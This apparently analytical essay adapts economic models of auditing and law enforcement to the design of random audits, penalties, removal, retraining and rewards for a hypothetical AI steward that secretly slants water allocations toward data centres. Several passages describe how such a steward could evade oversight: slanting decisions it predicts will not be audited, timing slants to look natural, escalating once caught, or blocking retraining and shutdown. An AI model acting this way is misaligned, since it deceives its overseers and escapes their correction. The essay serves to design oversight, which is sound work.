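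### Why overseers might stop auditing

Random audits also depend on the overseers keeping a promise to carry them out. If the audits work and the steward never slants, every audit takes 100 hours and finds nothing, and the overseers start to doubt that auditing is worthwhile. Border and Sobel's tax collector has two reasons to skip an audit. Since everyone has reported honestly, the collector already knows what the audit will show. And in an efficient scheme, an honest taxpayer pays no more after an audit than without one, and often gets a rebate, so the collector may have to pay for both the audit and the rebate.

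Commitment is the overseers' ability to bind themselves in advance to audits and penalties that they may later prefer to skip. In a small game without commitment, the steward chooses whether to slant each decision while the overseers choose whether to audit it, and neither sees the other's choice. The steward gains 1 from a slant and loses 4 if an audit finds it. An audit always finds and corrects a slant. The overseers lose 1 when they audit and 5 when a slant goes uncorrected.

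| | Overseers audit | Overseers don't audit |
|---|---|---|
| Steward slants | Steward −3, overseers −1 | Steward +1, overseers −5 |
| Steward is honest | Steward 0, overseers −1 | Steward 0, overseers 0 |

Neither side can settle on always making the same choice. If the overseers never audit, the steward slants its decisions, which gives them a reason to audit. If they always audit, the steward is honest, which gives them a reason to stop. The only stable outcome is for both to choose at random, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its options. The steward is indifferent when the chance of an audit is G/F, or 25 percent. The overseers are indifferent when the cost of an audit, 1, equals the expected harm from skipping it, which is 5 times the chance of a slant, so the steward slants 20 percent of its decisions.

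If the penalty doubled to 8 and the overseers kept auditing a quarter of decisions, the steward would stop slanting. The overseers would then cut back because their audits found nothing, stopping at 12.5 percent, where the steward again does equally well by slanting or being honest. The doubled penalty therefore halves the audit rate, but the steward still slants 20 percent of its decisions, because that figure depends only on how much the overseers lose from audits and slants.

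With commitment, a heavier penalty also allows fewer audits, but there are no slants. Das and colleagues prove a version of this for an authority that can commit: if the penalty doubles, the authority can halve its audit rates and everyone will behave as before. In the small game, if overseers could commit to auditing just over 25 percent of decisions, they would prevent all slants and their average loss would be about 0.25 per decision. Without commitment, their average loss is 1 per decision.

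Real overseers would probably lose interest more slowly than those in the game. They wouldn't know what the steward wanted or whether the penalty deterred it, so they would still learn something from an audit that found nothing. After ten years of clean audits, however, they would learn less from each one, and a finance ministry looking for savings might want to cut the audits.

Border and Sobel offer two ways for brigands to make their promises believable. The brigands could swear by a god known to be strong and vindictive, or set up a bureaucracy whose staff have their own reasons to follow the rules. The second would suit a steward's overseers better. A law could fix the number of audits each year and assign them to a separate office with its own budget. The office should judge its auditors on how thoroughly they work, not on how many slants they find, because a bonus for each slant would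 tempt them to produce false findings and give them no reason to examine a steward they believed to be honest.

### Drawing after the decision is final

In Townsend's random scheme, the company reports its earnings before anyone consults the urn. Kattwinkel and Preusser also have the agent hand over its payment before the audit draw. If the overseers drew their 100 decisions in January and the steward learned which ones they were, it could decide those honestly and slant the other 9,900 without risk. The audit probability would still be 1 percent on paper, but the steward would know it was zero for those 9,900.

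Drawing the decisions early and relying on secrecy would be risky, because the auditors' preparations can reveal which ones were picked. For example, auditors might book five water experts for a week in June or ask for extra readings from one reservoir. Holding the draw after the steward can no longer change its decision or anything in the file is safer. The overseers would then have to preserve the evidence and the exact version of the steward for all 10,000 decisions, since any of them might be drawn.

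The overseers should draw the decisions to audit at random only after the steward has made them, but they should announce the audit probability in advance, because an audit that the steward doesn't expect can't deter it. Das and colleagues found that an authority gains nothing by waiting to see the reports before it sets its audit rates, if it can buy as many audits as it wants at a fixed price and penalties grow proportionally no faster than payments.

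Both sides know that Townsend's urn produces the agreed odds. The overseers could similarly hold a public draw with numbered balls, which would be harder for a capable steward to predict than a computer's random numbers. A public draw would also help the overseers keep their commitment to audit, because everyone would know which audits were due and could ask about any that didn't happen.

### When suspicion is a better guide

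Random draws waste effort on decisions that almost certainly contain no slant. The US Supreme Court chooses which appeals to hear, and *Strategic Auditing in a Political Hierarchy* (Cameron, Segal and Songer, 2000) examines how it chose among cases about police searches. In each case, a lower court had either let the prosecution use the evidence from a search or excluded it. The paper models a conservative Supreme Court overseeing a more liberal lower court. The Supreme Court can easily see some facts, such as whether the police searched a home or a car. It learns others, such as whether the police had good grounds for the search, only if it takes the case.

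When a liberal lower court admits the evidence, the model's Supreme Court never reviews the case, because it would certainly have admitted the evidence too. When the lower court excludes the evidence, the Supreme Court lets the exclusion stand if the visible facts show that the search was very intrusive. Otherwise, it reviews the case with some probability, so it still chooses cases at random, but only among decisions that look suspicious.

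The model's Supreme Court can't commit to a review rate, and the result is similar to that of the small game. The lower court loses 1 from a wrong outcome and a further ε from the embarrassment of a reversal. The Supreme Court reviews suspicious exclusions with probability 1/(1 + ε), so it reviews two thirds of them if ε is one half, but only half if ε is 1. The chance that a suspicious exclusion deserves reversal stays the same, because it depends on how burdensome a review is for the Supreme Court, not on how much a reversal hurts the lower court.

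Cameron and colleagues tested the model on about 270 search cases appealed to the Supreme Court between 1972 and 1986, when the Court was fairly conservative. If the lower court had admitted the evidence, the estimated chance of review was close to zero, rising to about 15 percent for the most intrusive searches. If a liberal judge had written an opinion excluding the evidence, the chance was about 50 percent, however intrusive the search. If a more conservative judge had excluded it, the chance was about 50 percent for less intrusive searches and 18 percent for more intrusive ones, though the statistical evidence for this drop was fairly weak.

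The large gap between admitted and excluded evidence fits the model well, but it may have another cause. When a court excludes evidence, the prosecution loses, and the Supreme Court is much more likely to take a case when the Solicitor General, the government's chief advocate there, is involved. The researchers also studied just one area of law under one chief justice, and they had to infer judges' politics from details such as religion, region and the party of the appointing president.

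The water steward's overseers could copy this approach if they knew the steward favoured the east. Suppose 1,000 of its 10,000 decisions give the east a high share in seasons when the gauges show little difference between the regions. If the overseers choose all 100 audits at random from these, each of these decisions has a one in ten chance of being audited instead of one in a hundred. Auditing on suspicion works better than a plain random draw when visible facts like these separate the decisions that are likely to be slanted from the rest.

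Auditing only the decisions that look suspicious also lets the steward predict which ones will escape an audit. In the Supreme Court model, the lower court decides as it likes whenever a search looks intrusive enough to escape review. A steward could likewise slant its decisions only in seasons when the eastern reservoirs really are low and a high share looks natural. If every decision had at least a small chance of an audit, the steward could never be certain of escaping one.

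A fixed budget also creates a problem for audits based on suspicion. In Das and colleagues' example with payments of 1 and 2, suppose there are 1,000 applicants and enough money for 200 audits. If everyone is honest, 500 people claim the larger payment and 40 percent of them are audited, which is more than the 25 percent needed to deter lying. But if everyone claims the larger payment, the 200 audits cover only 20 percent of the claims, and lying becomes profitable. Das and colleagues prove that if the budget covers at most a quarter of the applicants in this example, no way of assigning the audits can rule out everyone lying at once.

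A thousand applicants might find it hard to coordinate this, but a single steward makes all of its own decisions. If it gave the east a suspiciously high share 5,000 times instead of 1,000, each of those decisions would have a 2 percent chance of being audited instead of 10 percent, although the overseers might well notice the jump. If the overseers drew at random from all 10,000 decisions, the chance would stay at 1 percent however many the steward slanted.

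## What penalty and what chance of audit would deter an AI steward?

Whether a 1 percent chance of an audit could keep a steward honest depends on what the steward would lose if auditors found a slant. Economists usually approach such questions with a model of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that people break the law when doing so is worth more to them, on average, than any other use of their time and money.

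### The condition for one decision

Suppose that slanting one decision is worth g to the steward, by its own valuation, and that it keeps this gain even if auditors later find the slant. An audit catches the slant with probability p × q, and the steward then loses S. Its average loss is p × q × S, so slanting doesn't pay as long as

p × q × S ≥ g.

In the earlier example, p × q is one in 200, so the penalty S has to be at least 200 times the gain g. The water authority that inspected farming districts needed a penalty of only four times the gain, because it visited a quarter of the districts that reported low reservoirs and its inspectors never missed a lie.

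Overseers can make up for a lower chance of an audit with a heavier penalty. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one in ten chance of conviction, which is an expected punishment of $100. If the steward's overseers audited one decision a year instead of 100, they would need a penalty of 20,000g but would spend 100 hours on audits instead of 10,000.

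Becker argued that if offenders care only about the average punishment, the cheapest policy is to convict very few of them and punish those few extremely severely. This saves most of the police and court time without changing the average punishment. He thought the saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few of their criminals and punished those they caught so harshly.

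Offenders may not respond only to the average penalty, though. In Becker's model, doubling the chance of conviction deters people who like risk more than doubling the punishment does, while doubling the punishment works better on people who dislike risk. Becker quoted Lord Shawness's opinion that "certainty of detection is far more important than severity of punishment", and inferred that, if this is right, offenders must like risk, at least over the range of punishments they face. Nobody knows how a steward would respond to risk, and only experiments can show whether trained AI systems respond to threatened penalties at all. If a steward paid little attention to tiny chances of a large loss, more audits would deter it better than a heavier penalty.

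### One penalty for many slants

The condition applies to a steward deciding whether to slant a single decision, but the steward that always gives the east 60 percent slants nearly all of its decisions. Suppose the overseers impose one penalty of 200g at the end of the year if their audits have found any slants. If the steward slants n decisions, the chance that the audits find at least one is about 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ.

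| Decisions slanted | Chance of a finding | Average loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1g | 1g |
| 100 | 39% | 79g | 100g |
| 1,000 | 99% | 199g | 1,000g |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 200g | 10,000g |

By the thousandth slant, a finding is almost certain, so further slants add almost nothing to the steward's expected penalty. To deter it from slanting every decision, a single penalty would have to be at least 10,000g, the total gain from a year of slants.

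Stigler illustrates the same problem with a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 and so might as well take $5,000. Marginal deterrence, the extra discouragement an offender faces for each further or larger offence, requires the expected penalty to rise with the gain.

How the penalty grows with the slant also matters within a single decision. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes 2000) explains that once a firm has decided to break an emission limit, how far it exceeds the limit depends only on how quickly the penalty grows with the excess. A steward that would lose 200g for any slant has no reason to stop at five extra points when it could take ten. The overseers would have to make the penalty proportional to the size of the slant, which their auditors could estimate only roughly. The five experts who decided the river case blind, for example, gave answers from 47 to 59.

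Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, studied an authority that monitors mild and serious offences at the same rate but can punish them differently. Overseers who audit decisions at random are in the same position. Mookherjee and Png found that for less harmful acts the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm, and that some very minor acts should be legal. Overseers might similarly ignore slants of one or two points, since auditors could hardly tell them from honest disagreement.

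A separate penalty of 200g for each slant found would also restore marginal deterrence. If a steward slanted 1,000 decisions, auditors would find five of the slants on average, so its expected loss would be 1,000g, equal to its gain. This works for fines but not for removal, because overseers can remove a steward only once.

Another option is to audit the steward's past decisions whenever an audit finds a violation. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes an earlier experiment by Alm and colleagues in which anyone caught cheating was then certain to have either their previous reports or their future ones audited. People were more honest when the follow-up audits covered previous reports, because those who expected audits of future reports could cheat until they were caught and then behave for a while.

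If a finding exposed every earlier slant, a steward with 1,000 of them would be 99 percent likely to lose them all, and a penalty only slightly larger than g for each would deter it. Re-examining the decisions with deep audits would take far too long, since 1,000 audits need 100,000 hours. But auditors who had discovered the steward's interest in data centres could change the data centres' locations in every stored file, have the steward decide again and see which answers changed.

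Backward audits do little to deter a steward that rarely slants its decisions. Stigler observed that criminals have a strong incentive to make very few attempts at very large sums, because the chance of arrest builds up with each offence. The steward might gain 1,000g by favouring the data centres when deciding where to build a dam, but lose only g on average if the penalty stayed at 200g. The overseers could raise the penalty for such decisions, or audit all of them. If there were 20 a year, auditing them all would reduce the chance of an audit for ordinary decisions only from 1 percent to about 0.8 percent.

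### Removing the steward after a finding

Even if the threat of a penalty did not deter the steward, the overseers could limit the damage by removing it as soon as an audit confirmed a slant. They would have to choose decisions for audit throughout the year, shortly after each became final, instead of holding one draw in December. A steward that slanted every decision would then slant 1/(pq), or 200, on average before its removal, including the one that exposed it. At 10,000 decisions a year, that would take about a week. About one in twenty such stewards would slant more than 600.

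The audit also takes time. If four weeks pass between the draw and a confirmed finding, the steward makes roughly 770 more decisions, for a total of about 970. Since its slant averages ten points, the east would receive about 97 whole allocations' worth of extra water, compared with 1,000 over a full year. Most of that comes from the four-week wait, so faster audits would help more than extra ones. The overseers could hardly suspend the steward during each audit, because with 100 audits a year they would nearly always have several in progress. But they could keep the result of each draw secret until the audit was over. Otherwise, a steward that saw one of its slanted decisions drawn might conclude that it had little left to lose and slant every decision until its removal.

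Removing the steward promptly after a finding also reduces the penalty needed to deter it. A steward that can slant decisions only until the first finding gains 200g on average if removal is immediate, or 970g with the four-week delay. A penalty equal to that gain is enough, instead of 10,000g.

But removal in itself might not be much of a penalty. If the steward values running the river only for the chance to favour data centres, it gains nothing by being honest, but it comes out 200g ahead if it slants its decisions until the overseers remove it. Removal deters only a steward that gets something else from the job, or one that is behaving well for now because it hopes to slant decisions later, when the audits have lapsed. Removing any other steward limits the damage but doesn't deter the slanting.

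### What false findings cost

Removal after a single finding is hard on honest stewards. Suppose auditors wrongly report a slant in 2 percent of the honest decisions they examine. With 100 audits a year, an honest steward would have an 87 percent chance of at least one false finding in a year. It would last 50 audits on average, or half a year, while a steward that slanted everything would last two. The rule removes the worst stewards much sooner, but within a few years it would also remove almost all the honest ones.

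If a second audit had to confirm every finding, and the two audits' mistakes were independent, the false-finding rate would fall to 0.04 percent and an honest steward's chance of removal would be about 4 percent a year. However, if each audit recognises half of all slants, the two together would confirm only a quarter. The penalty needed for a single decision would double to 400g, and a steward could expect to slant twice as many decisions before a finding. The mistakes may also not be independent, since two panels given the same incomplete file could go wrong in the same way.

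False findings also weaken deterrence. Stigler points out that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because obeying the law no longer protects people from punishment. If a is the false-finding rate, slanting a decision adds only p × (q − a) × S to the steward's average loss. At a rate of 2 percent, the penalty has to rise from 200g to 208g. If the overseers relied on the five-expert panel alone, which reports a slant in a third of honest decisions, the penalty would have to be 600g. Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov derive a similar result in *Certainty and Severity of Sanctions* for inspectors who judge honest and dishonest people with equal accuracy. A penalty has half the force it would have with perfect inspectors if they are right three quarters of the time, and no penalty deters anyone if they are right only half of the time.

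An honest steward might also make worse decisions to protect itself. Heyes notes that firms at risk of wrongful penalties sometimes do more than the law requires, to be safe. A steward that believed the east should get 58 percent might choose 52, because fewer experts would object. It would then be withholding the knowledge the government appointed it to use.

Overseers would not avoid these problems by taking Becker's advice and auditing less. With one audit a year, an honest steward's chance of a false finding would fall from 87 percent to 2 percent, but the penalty for each finding would rise from 200g to 20,000g, so its average loss would still be 400g a year.

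People behave differently when a mistake would be disastrous. Becker acknowledged that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishment is severe, which could offset the savings from punishing rarely but severely. If overseers doubled the penalty and auditors then demanded so much more proof that q fell from a half to a quarter, the heavier penalty would deter no better than the old one. The economist Winston Harrington, whom Heyes quotes, thought that "severe but rarely used penalties might seem capricious and unfair", and that this puts a political limit on their size. Block and Sidak conclude in *The Cost of Antitrust Deterrence* that it is not best to threaten price-fixers with exorbitant penalties and a minimal chance of enforcement, because prosecutors and judges sometimes mistake healthy competition for collusion. Overseers who did one audit a year would also have almost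 no way of learning how often their audits went wrong.

Some penalties also harm the people who impose them. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell 2005) treats a fine as a transfer of money with no net loss to society, but prison as a burden on both the prisoner and the state. Removing a good steward is more like prison, because the public loses the steward's decisions. If the threat of removal deterred every slant and never fell on an honest steward, it would do no harm, because the overseers would never have to carry it out. With a 2 percent error rate, they would have to carry it out regularly.

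### What could a steward lose?

A fine cannot exceed what the offender owns, so Polinsky and Shavell expect fines to deter too little when the harm is greater than the offender's wealth. Firms can lower this limit on purpose, and Heyes cites evidence that large American companies put their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets. Fines would not deter a steward that owned nothing. Its overseers could threaten only things that it values and they control, and together these would have to be worth at least 200g to it.

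The mildest response to a finding is to reverse the decision. This doesn't deter the steward from slanting the next one, because it loses only what it gained from the slant that was caught and keeps the gains from the 199 in every 200 that nobody catches. Reversal works only if the harm can be undone. The west can get its water back next season, but orchards that died in the meantime are lost, and a new road is close to permanent. Reversal also requires someone other than the steward to control the gates.

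After a finding, the overseers could narrow the steward's margin, which would limit its slant even in later decisions that can't be undone. The steward would struggle to resist this unnoticed, because anyone can see whether a share is outside the new range. But the threat is weak for the same reason that removal is. It takes away opportunities to slant, which an honest steward would not have used, and the steward loses something more only if it cares about dividing the water well. If the finding was false, the narrower margin would give the public worse decisions with no benefit.

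More frequent audits make other penalties more effective, though they are also not a loss in themselves. If the audit probability rose from 1 to 10 percent after a finding, the penalty needed for each later decision would fall from 200g to 20g. Harrington showed in 1988 that moving firms between light and strict inspection can produce more compliance than the fines alone would suggest. Firms in his model start to obey a rule even when obeying costs more than the expected fine, because it may get them out of the strict group.

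Cason and Gangadharan tested this on 114 students at Purdue University, who repeatedly chose whether to comply with a rule or violate it. Students in the lightly inspected group faced a 20 percent chance of inspection and a fine of 50. In the strict group, the chance was 50 percent and the fine 300. Inspectors moved anyone they caught in the lightly inspected group to the strict group, and students who passed an inspection there had some chance of moving back. In one version, complying cost 200, more than the average fine of 150 per violation in the strict group. Students in the strict group violated the rule 37 percent of the time when passing an inspection gave them a 90 percent chance of moving back, and 49 percent of the time when it gave them a 10 percent chance.

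Students behaved better under strict inspection partly to get back to the lightly inspected group, where they could break the rule more freely. In the version with the 90 percent chance, students in that group broke it 89 percent of the time, and about 70 percent of choices across both groups were violations. A regulator with few inspectors might accept that tradeoff, but a steward's overseers would be getting honest decisions now in exchange for slanted ones later, some of which might be irreversible.

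The students also did not switch completely between obeying and violating when the incentives changed. In the lightly inspected group, 17 percent of choices were violations even when complying cost only 7 and the average fine was 10. A penalty just above the threshold may therefore be too small if stewards behave like the students. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) shows that Harrington's result depends heavily on firms being identical and on the regulator knowing their compliance costs. Overseers know even less about what a slant is worth to a steward than regulators know about those costs.

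A regulator could also add a third group, whose members stay under strict inspection permanently. Cason and Gangadharan note that this can greatly reduce violations in theory, but that if inspectors sometimes accuse the innocent, every firm eventually ends up in that group. An honest steward with two false findings a year would soon be there too.

Retraining is meant to correct the steward so that it no longer favours data centres. It could deter a steward that expected to promote data centres in another way or at a later time, because a retrained steward would no longer want to. But the overseers would need to know which aim to remove and have a way to check that it was gone. Replacing the steward would require a different system, because a fresh copy of the same model, unlike the successor to a corrupt official, would probably have the same slant. The overseers should also suspect every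 other copy of the old model. If the same model ran ten rivers, a finding against it on one could lead to its removal from all ten. However, the more people relied on it, the more reluctant the overseers might be to turn it off. Neither retraining nor replacement undoes a past decision, and both fail if the steward can prevent people from modifying it or shutting it down.

### Promising the steward something

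If honest service brings the steward nothing, the overseers could reward it. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, asked how a government should pay officials who might take bribes. In their model, an official works for two periods, and the government sets the wage in each so that taking a bribe isn't worth the risk of getting caught. Such wages can be expensive, but the government can recover the cost by charging new officials an entrance fee. The fee works much like a bond that honest officials earn back through their wages.

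Overseers could promise a steward something it values, such as computing time for its own project, and deliver it only after the steward's term had ended and auditors had finished with its last decisions. Waiting matters because a steward near the end of its term has little else to lose. If the overseers also removed the steward after the first confirmed finding, with the four-week delay, the promise would have to be worth about 970g. Without removal, it would have to be worth 10,000g for each year of service. A steward that owned nothing could not pay an entrance fee, so the overseers would bear the whole cost.

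They could also reward each clean audit. In Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov's model, when everyone has to take part, a reward for passing an inspection encourages compliance as much as an equal penalty for failing one. But when people can stay out, heavier penalties drive away some who would have complied, because they fear being wrongly penalized, while rewards draw them in. Companies that could decline to supply a steward might respond the same way.

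Accurate audit findings matter even more for a promised benefit than for a fine. If one unconfirmed finding cancelled the benefit, an honest steward would have a 13 percent chance of still being owed it after a year, so the promise would give it little reason to stay honest.

The steward would also have to believe that the overseers would give it the promised reward. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that AI systems should have rights to own property and make contracts. A steward with such rights could hold its overseers to their promise, and they could fine it because it would own assets. The overseers would still need to know what the steward valued. A steward that valued only the growth of data centres would care about computing time only if it helped them grow. The overseers might have to openly promise such a steward a little growth to prevent it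 from secretly causing more.

No penalty helps much if the steward can block it. Heyes reviews models in which heavier fines backfire because firms contest them in court. In one, by Nowell and Shogren, a higher fine for illegal dumping can lead to more dumping because firms put more effort into fighting the penalty. If the steward could block a penalty with probability r, the condition for one decision would become p × q × (1 − r) × S ≥ g. With r at one half, S would have to double to 400g, and a heavier penalty might make the steward try harder to escape it. Withholding a promised benefit is harder for the steward to block, because the overseers only have to do nothing, whereas they have to act against the steward to reverse its decision, retrain it or remove it. This advantage lasts only as long as the steward cannot take the benefit for itself.

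## Is it better to audit more decisions or to audit each more deeply?

Overseers who cannot increase the penalty can still try to catch more slants, but only with the hours they have. Tax authorities are usually in the same position. Rablen (2014), in *Audit probability versus effectiveness*, points out that fines have to stay roughly in proportion to how serious people think an offence is, and cites a survey that ranked tax evasion only slightly above stealing a bicycle. However, a tax authority can readily change the number and thoroughness of its audits.

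The water steward's overseers have 10,000 hours a year for 10,000 decisions. The earlier examples assumed 100-hour audits, but with the same budget the overseers could do 1,000 audits of ten hours each or 50 audits of 200 hours each.

### Detection per hour

Detection power depends on depth, so it can be written as q = h(L), where h is the curve that relates the hours spent on an audit to the chance of recognising a slant. In this example p is 1/L, so the chance of catching a given slanted decision is

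p × q = h(L)/L.

If an audit of L hours detects a slant with probability h(L), then h(L)/L is the detection probability per hour of auditing. With a budget of B hours and N decisions, the chance of catching a given slant is (B/N) × h(L)/L. A larger budget raises this chance but doesn't change the best depth, at least until there are enough hours to audit every decision at that depth. The penalty needed to deter a single slant is g/(p × q), where g is the steward's gain from the slant, p is the chance that the decision is audited, and q = h(L). The depth with the most detection per hour therefore also requires the smallest penalty.

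To find that depth, overseers can compare what the next hour of an audit would add with the average for the hours before it. Suppose 20 hours on a file give auditors a 10 percent chance of recognising a slant, an average of half a percentage point per hour. If the 21st hour would add more than half a point, they should carry on. If it would add less, and later hours would add no more, shorter audits of more files would catch more slants.

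### Slants that show early or late

Suppose every 100 hours of work halves the chance that a slant goes unnoticed, so that h(L) = 1 − 2^(−L/100). The overseers then recognise half of all slants in a 100-hour audit, as before, but only 6.7 percent in a ten-hour audit. They can do ten times as many ten-hour audits, though, so p × q rises from 0.005 to 0.0067. The penalty needed for a single decision falls from 200g to about 149g.

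This curve must be wrong about the first few hours, at least for slants within the margin. It treats the first hour as the most productive, so shorter audits are always better and the best plan is to spend one hour on every decision, which gives 0.0069. But the reasonableness review already takes that much effort, and the steward passes it every season.

Suppose instead that the first 50 hours reveal nothing, because auditors spend them collecting gauge readings, restoring the right version of the steward and briefing experts. After that, every 50 hours halves the chance of missing the slant, so h(L) = 1 − 2^(−(L−50)/50). Auditors again recognise half of all slants in 100-hour audits, but they recognise none in ten-hour audits, however many they do. The best depth is about 121 hours, which allows 83 audits and gives p × q of about 0.0052.

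| Hours per audit | Audits per year | p × q if slants show early | p × q if slants show late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.0067 | 0 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.0059 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 121 | 83 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 |
| 200 | 50 | 0.0038 | 0.0044 |

The right depth therefore depends on whether a slant shows early or late in an audit, which nobody has measured for a steward. Without good evidence that slants show early, long audits are the safer choice. Overseers who choose 121-hour audits catch 30 percent fewer slants than they could have if slants show early, but those who choose ten-hour audits catch none if slants show late.

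False findings are another reason to prefer long audits. With an error rate of 2 percent at any depth, an honest steward would face 20 false findings a year from ten-hour audits instead of two from 100-hour ones. Short audits also lose their advantage in deterrence, even when slants show early, because p × (q − a), where a is the error rate, is 0.0047 for the ten-hour audits and 0.0048 for the 100-hour ones. (A quick audit might have a lower error rate because it reports fewer findings of any kind, or a higher one because it rests on less evidence.)

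The argument for long audits is weaker if auditors can reuse the slow preparatory work from one audit to the next. Suppose they spent 50 hours building a program to run the data-centre swap on any stored file. If an audit needed no other preparation, each one would start producing results in its first hour, and ten-hour audits would give p × q of about 0.013, more than double the best figure for slants that show late. But rechecking one season's crop surveys does little to prepare auditors for the next season's. Overseers might therefore run some tests on thousands of decisions and reserve the slow work for a few.

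### When evasion pays even after an audit

So far q has been the chance that an audit detects a slant, in which case the steward loses all of S. In Rablen's model, an audit always detects some of what the taxpayer evaded, and q is the share it detects.

All taxpayers in the model have the same income y, which the authority can't see. Each declares an amount x and pays tax on it at rate θ. The authority announces p and q in advance and chooses whom to audit at random. An audited taxpayer pays f times the evaded tax that the audit finds, where f is greater than 1 and includes the tax itself. The taxpayer therefore ends up with

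y − θx without an audit, and
y − θx − qfθ(y − x) with one.

Taxpayers choose x to maximize their expected utility. They are risk-averse, so a loss hurts them more than an equal gain pleases them, but a given gamble bothers them less as they get richer.

For every dollar of evaded tax, an audit costs the taxpayer qf dollars. If qf is less than 1, evasion is profitable even when an audit happens. Say a taxpayer evades $1,000, f is 1.5 and the audit finds half. The taxpayer pays $750 and keeps $250, so even an audit every year would not deter this person. With f at 1.5, audits have to find more than two thirds of the evasion to deter any of it. If p × q × f is at least 1, evasion makes no money on average and everyone declares everything. Between these limits, taxpayers may declare only part of their income.

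The tax authority in Rablen's model has a fixed budget and faces diminishing returns to depth, since inspectors find the most obvious evasion first and the rest takes increasingly long to find. His curve resembles the one for slants that show early. On such a curve, p × q always increases as audits become shorter and more numerous, so maximising it would mean auditing everybody lightly. But that could make q so low that evasion would be profitable even for people who were audited.

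An example with invented numbers shows how much the two rules can differ. Suppose the tax rate is 30 percent, f is 4 and the authority has 30 hours per taxpayer. Its audits find a share 1 − 2^(−L/100) of any evasion. Taxpayers have logarithmic utility, a common way to model risk aversion in which every doubling of income is worth the same.

| Share of taxpayers audited | Hours per audit | Share of evasion found | p × q | Income hidden | Collected per $100 of tax due |
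|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 19% | 0.19 | 100% | $75 |
| 30% | 100 | 50% | 0.15 | 93% | $63 |
| 10% | 300 | 88% | 0.09 | 61% | $61 |
| 5% | 600 | 98% | 0.05 | 64% | $49 |

Taxpayers hide the least when the authority audits roughly one in ten of them for 300 hours, even though p × q is then less than half of what it would be if the authority audited everyone. Risk-averse people will give up more to avoid the rare but heavy loss from deep audits of a few than the small, predictable cost of light audits of everyone. If taxpayers cared only about averages, they would compare p × q × f with 1, and only the product would matter.

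The last column shows why a tax authority might not choose the depth that produces the most honesty. Rablen assumes that it wants to maximise revenue, which includes fines as well as tax declared voluntarily. British law, he notes, requires the country's tax authority to do this. At the depth where people declare the most, slightly lighter and more frequent audits hardly change what they declare but raise more in fines. An authority that wants revenue will therefore audit more often and less deeply than one that wants compliance. Rablen derives this for cases where taxpayers declare part of their income. In the illustration, the authority would audit everyone and collect $75 of every $100 due, although nobody would declare anything. Rablen also finds that a larger budget can reduce voluntary compliance while revenue continues to rise.

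The overseers audit mainly to deter the steward from slanting the other 9,900 decisions, so they should choose the audit depth that deters most. An audit office judged by how many slants it found would have the same incentive as Rablen's tax authority. If slants show early in an audit and the steward slants every decision, 1,000 ten-hour audits would find 67 slants and 100 long ones would find 50, so the office would favour the short audits even if the long ones deterred more.

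Whether long audits deter more depends on the penalty. If the steward loses its post after any confirmed finding, q is one factor in the chance of losing it, and the product rule is correct. Rablen acknowledges that when audits find either everything or nothing, a taxpayer who calculates correctly should respond to a change in q as they would to an equivalent change in p. If the penalty is proportional to the size of the slant that auditors can prove, Rablen's threshold matters again. Suppose the steward gives the east ten points too many but auditors can prove only two of them. The penalty for each proven point then has to exceed five times the gain from each slanted one, or the steward will profit even when it is certain of an audit.

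In Rablen's model, taxpayers know exactly how much an audit will find, but a steward would not. He shows that uncertainty about the chance of an audit (p) makes no difference if taxpayers' estimates are right on average, because they care only about its expected value. When they are unsure how much an audit will find (q), he finds that the authority should do fewer and deeper audits, under further assumptions about taxpayers' beliefs and attitude to risk.

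### How taxpayers respond to shallow audits

Kasper and Alm (2022), in *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, varied both the chance of an audit and the share of undeclared income it found, in a Vienna laboratory experiment with 333 participants. In each of 28 rounds, participants received an income, decided how much of it to declare and paid 25 percent tax on that amount. They knew in advance how likely an audit was and what share it would find. Those audited paid twice the tax on whatever the audit found. In some rounds the chance of an audit was 18 percent and the audit found all undeclared income. In others the chance was 60 percent but the audit found only 30 percent, so the expected share found was 18 percent in both cases.

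Participants declared 54 percent of their income on average, and about 0.9 percentage points more for each extra point of p × q. For a given product, the mix of frequency and depth made no measurable difference, which favours the product rule over Rablen's threshold. In the rounds with the weakest audits, an audited participant who had hidden everything paid back only 60 to 80 percent of the evaded tax. Hiding income was therefore profitable even for those who were audited, and participants had a calculator that could show them this. Yet they declared about as much as they did when an audit would have found everything.

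However, Kasper and Alm kept the expected penalties so low that a reasonably risk-averse person who cared only about money would have declared nothing in any round. Participants who still declared half of their income probably had other motives, such as a belief that evasion is wrong. A steward that weighed only its own gains and losses might give the threshold more weight than they did.

Depth did matter after an audit. Kasper and Alm compared participants who had just been audited with others who had faced the same odds but escaped an audit. They estimate that an audit that found none of the undeclared income lowered the share of income declared in the next round by about five percentage points, while one that found all of it raised the share by about four. The effect lasted only one round. The evidence for the drop is also fairly weak, because every audit in the experiment found at least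 30 percent of undeclared income, so the estimate for an audit that found none is an extrapolation.

The participants already knew the odds, but a real taxpayer learns something about them from an audit. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, compared American audits done in person with audits done by post, which cover less ground. In the 1990s, the US tax authority did more than 80 percent of its audits of individuals in person, but by 2023 it did about 85 percent by post. The average audit in person costs $6,418, about eleven times as much as the average postal audit, which costs $564.

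Beer and colleagues used the tax returns of about 380,000 self-employed people. Their main results concern returns for 2014, when the tax authority audited over 3,000 of these people in person and almost 14,000 by post. The authority had chosen people who looked risky, so the researchers reweighted the unaudited taxpayers so that they resembled the audited ones on more than 200 measures, then compared how each group's reported tax changed.

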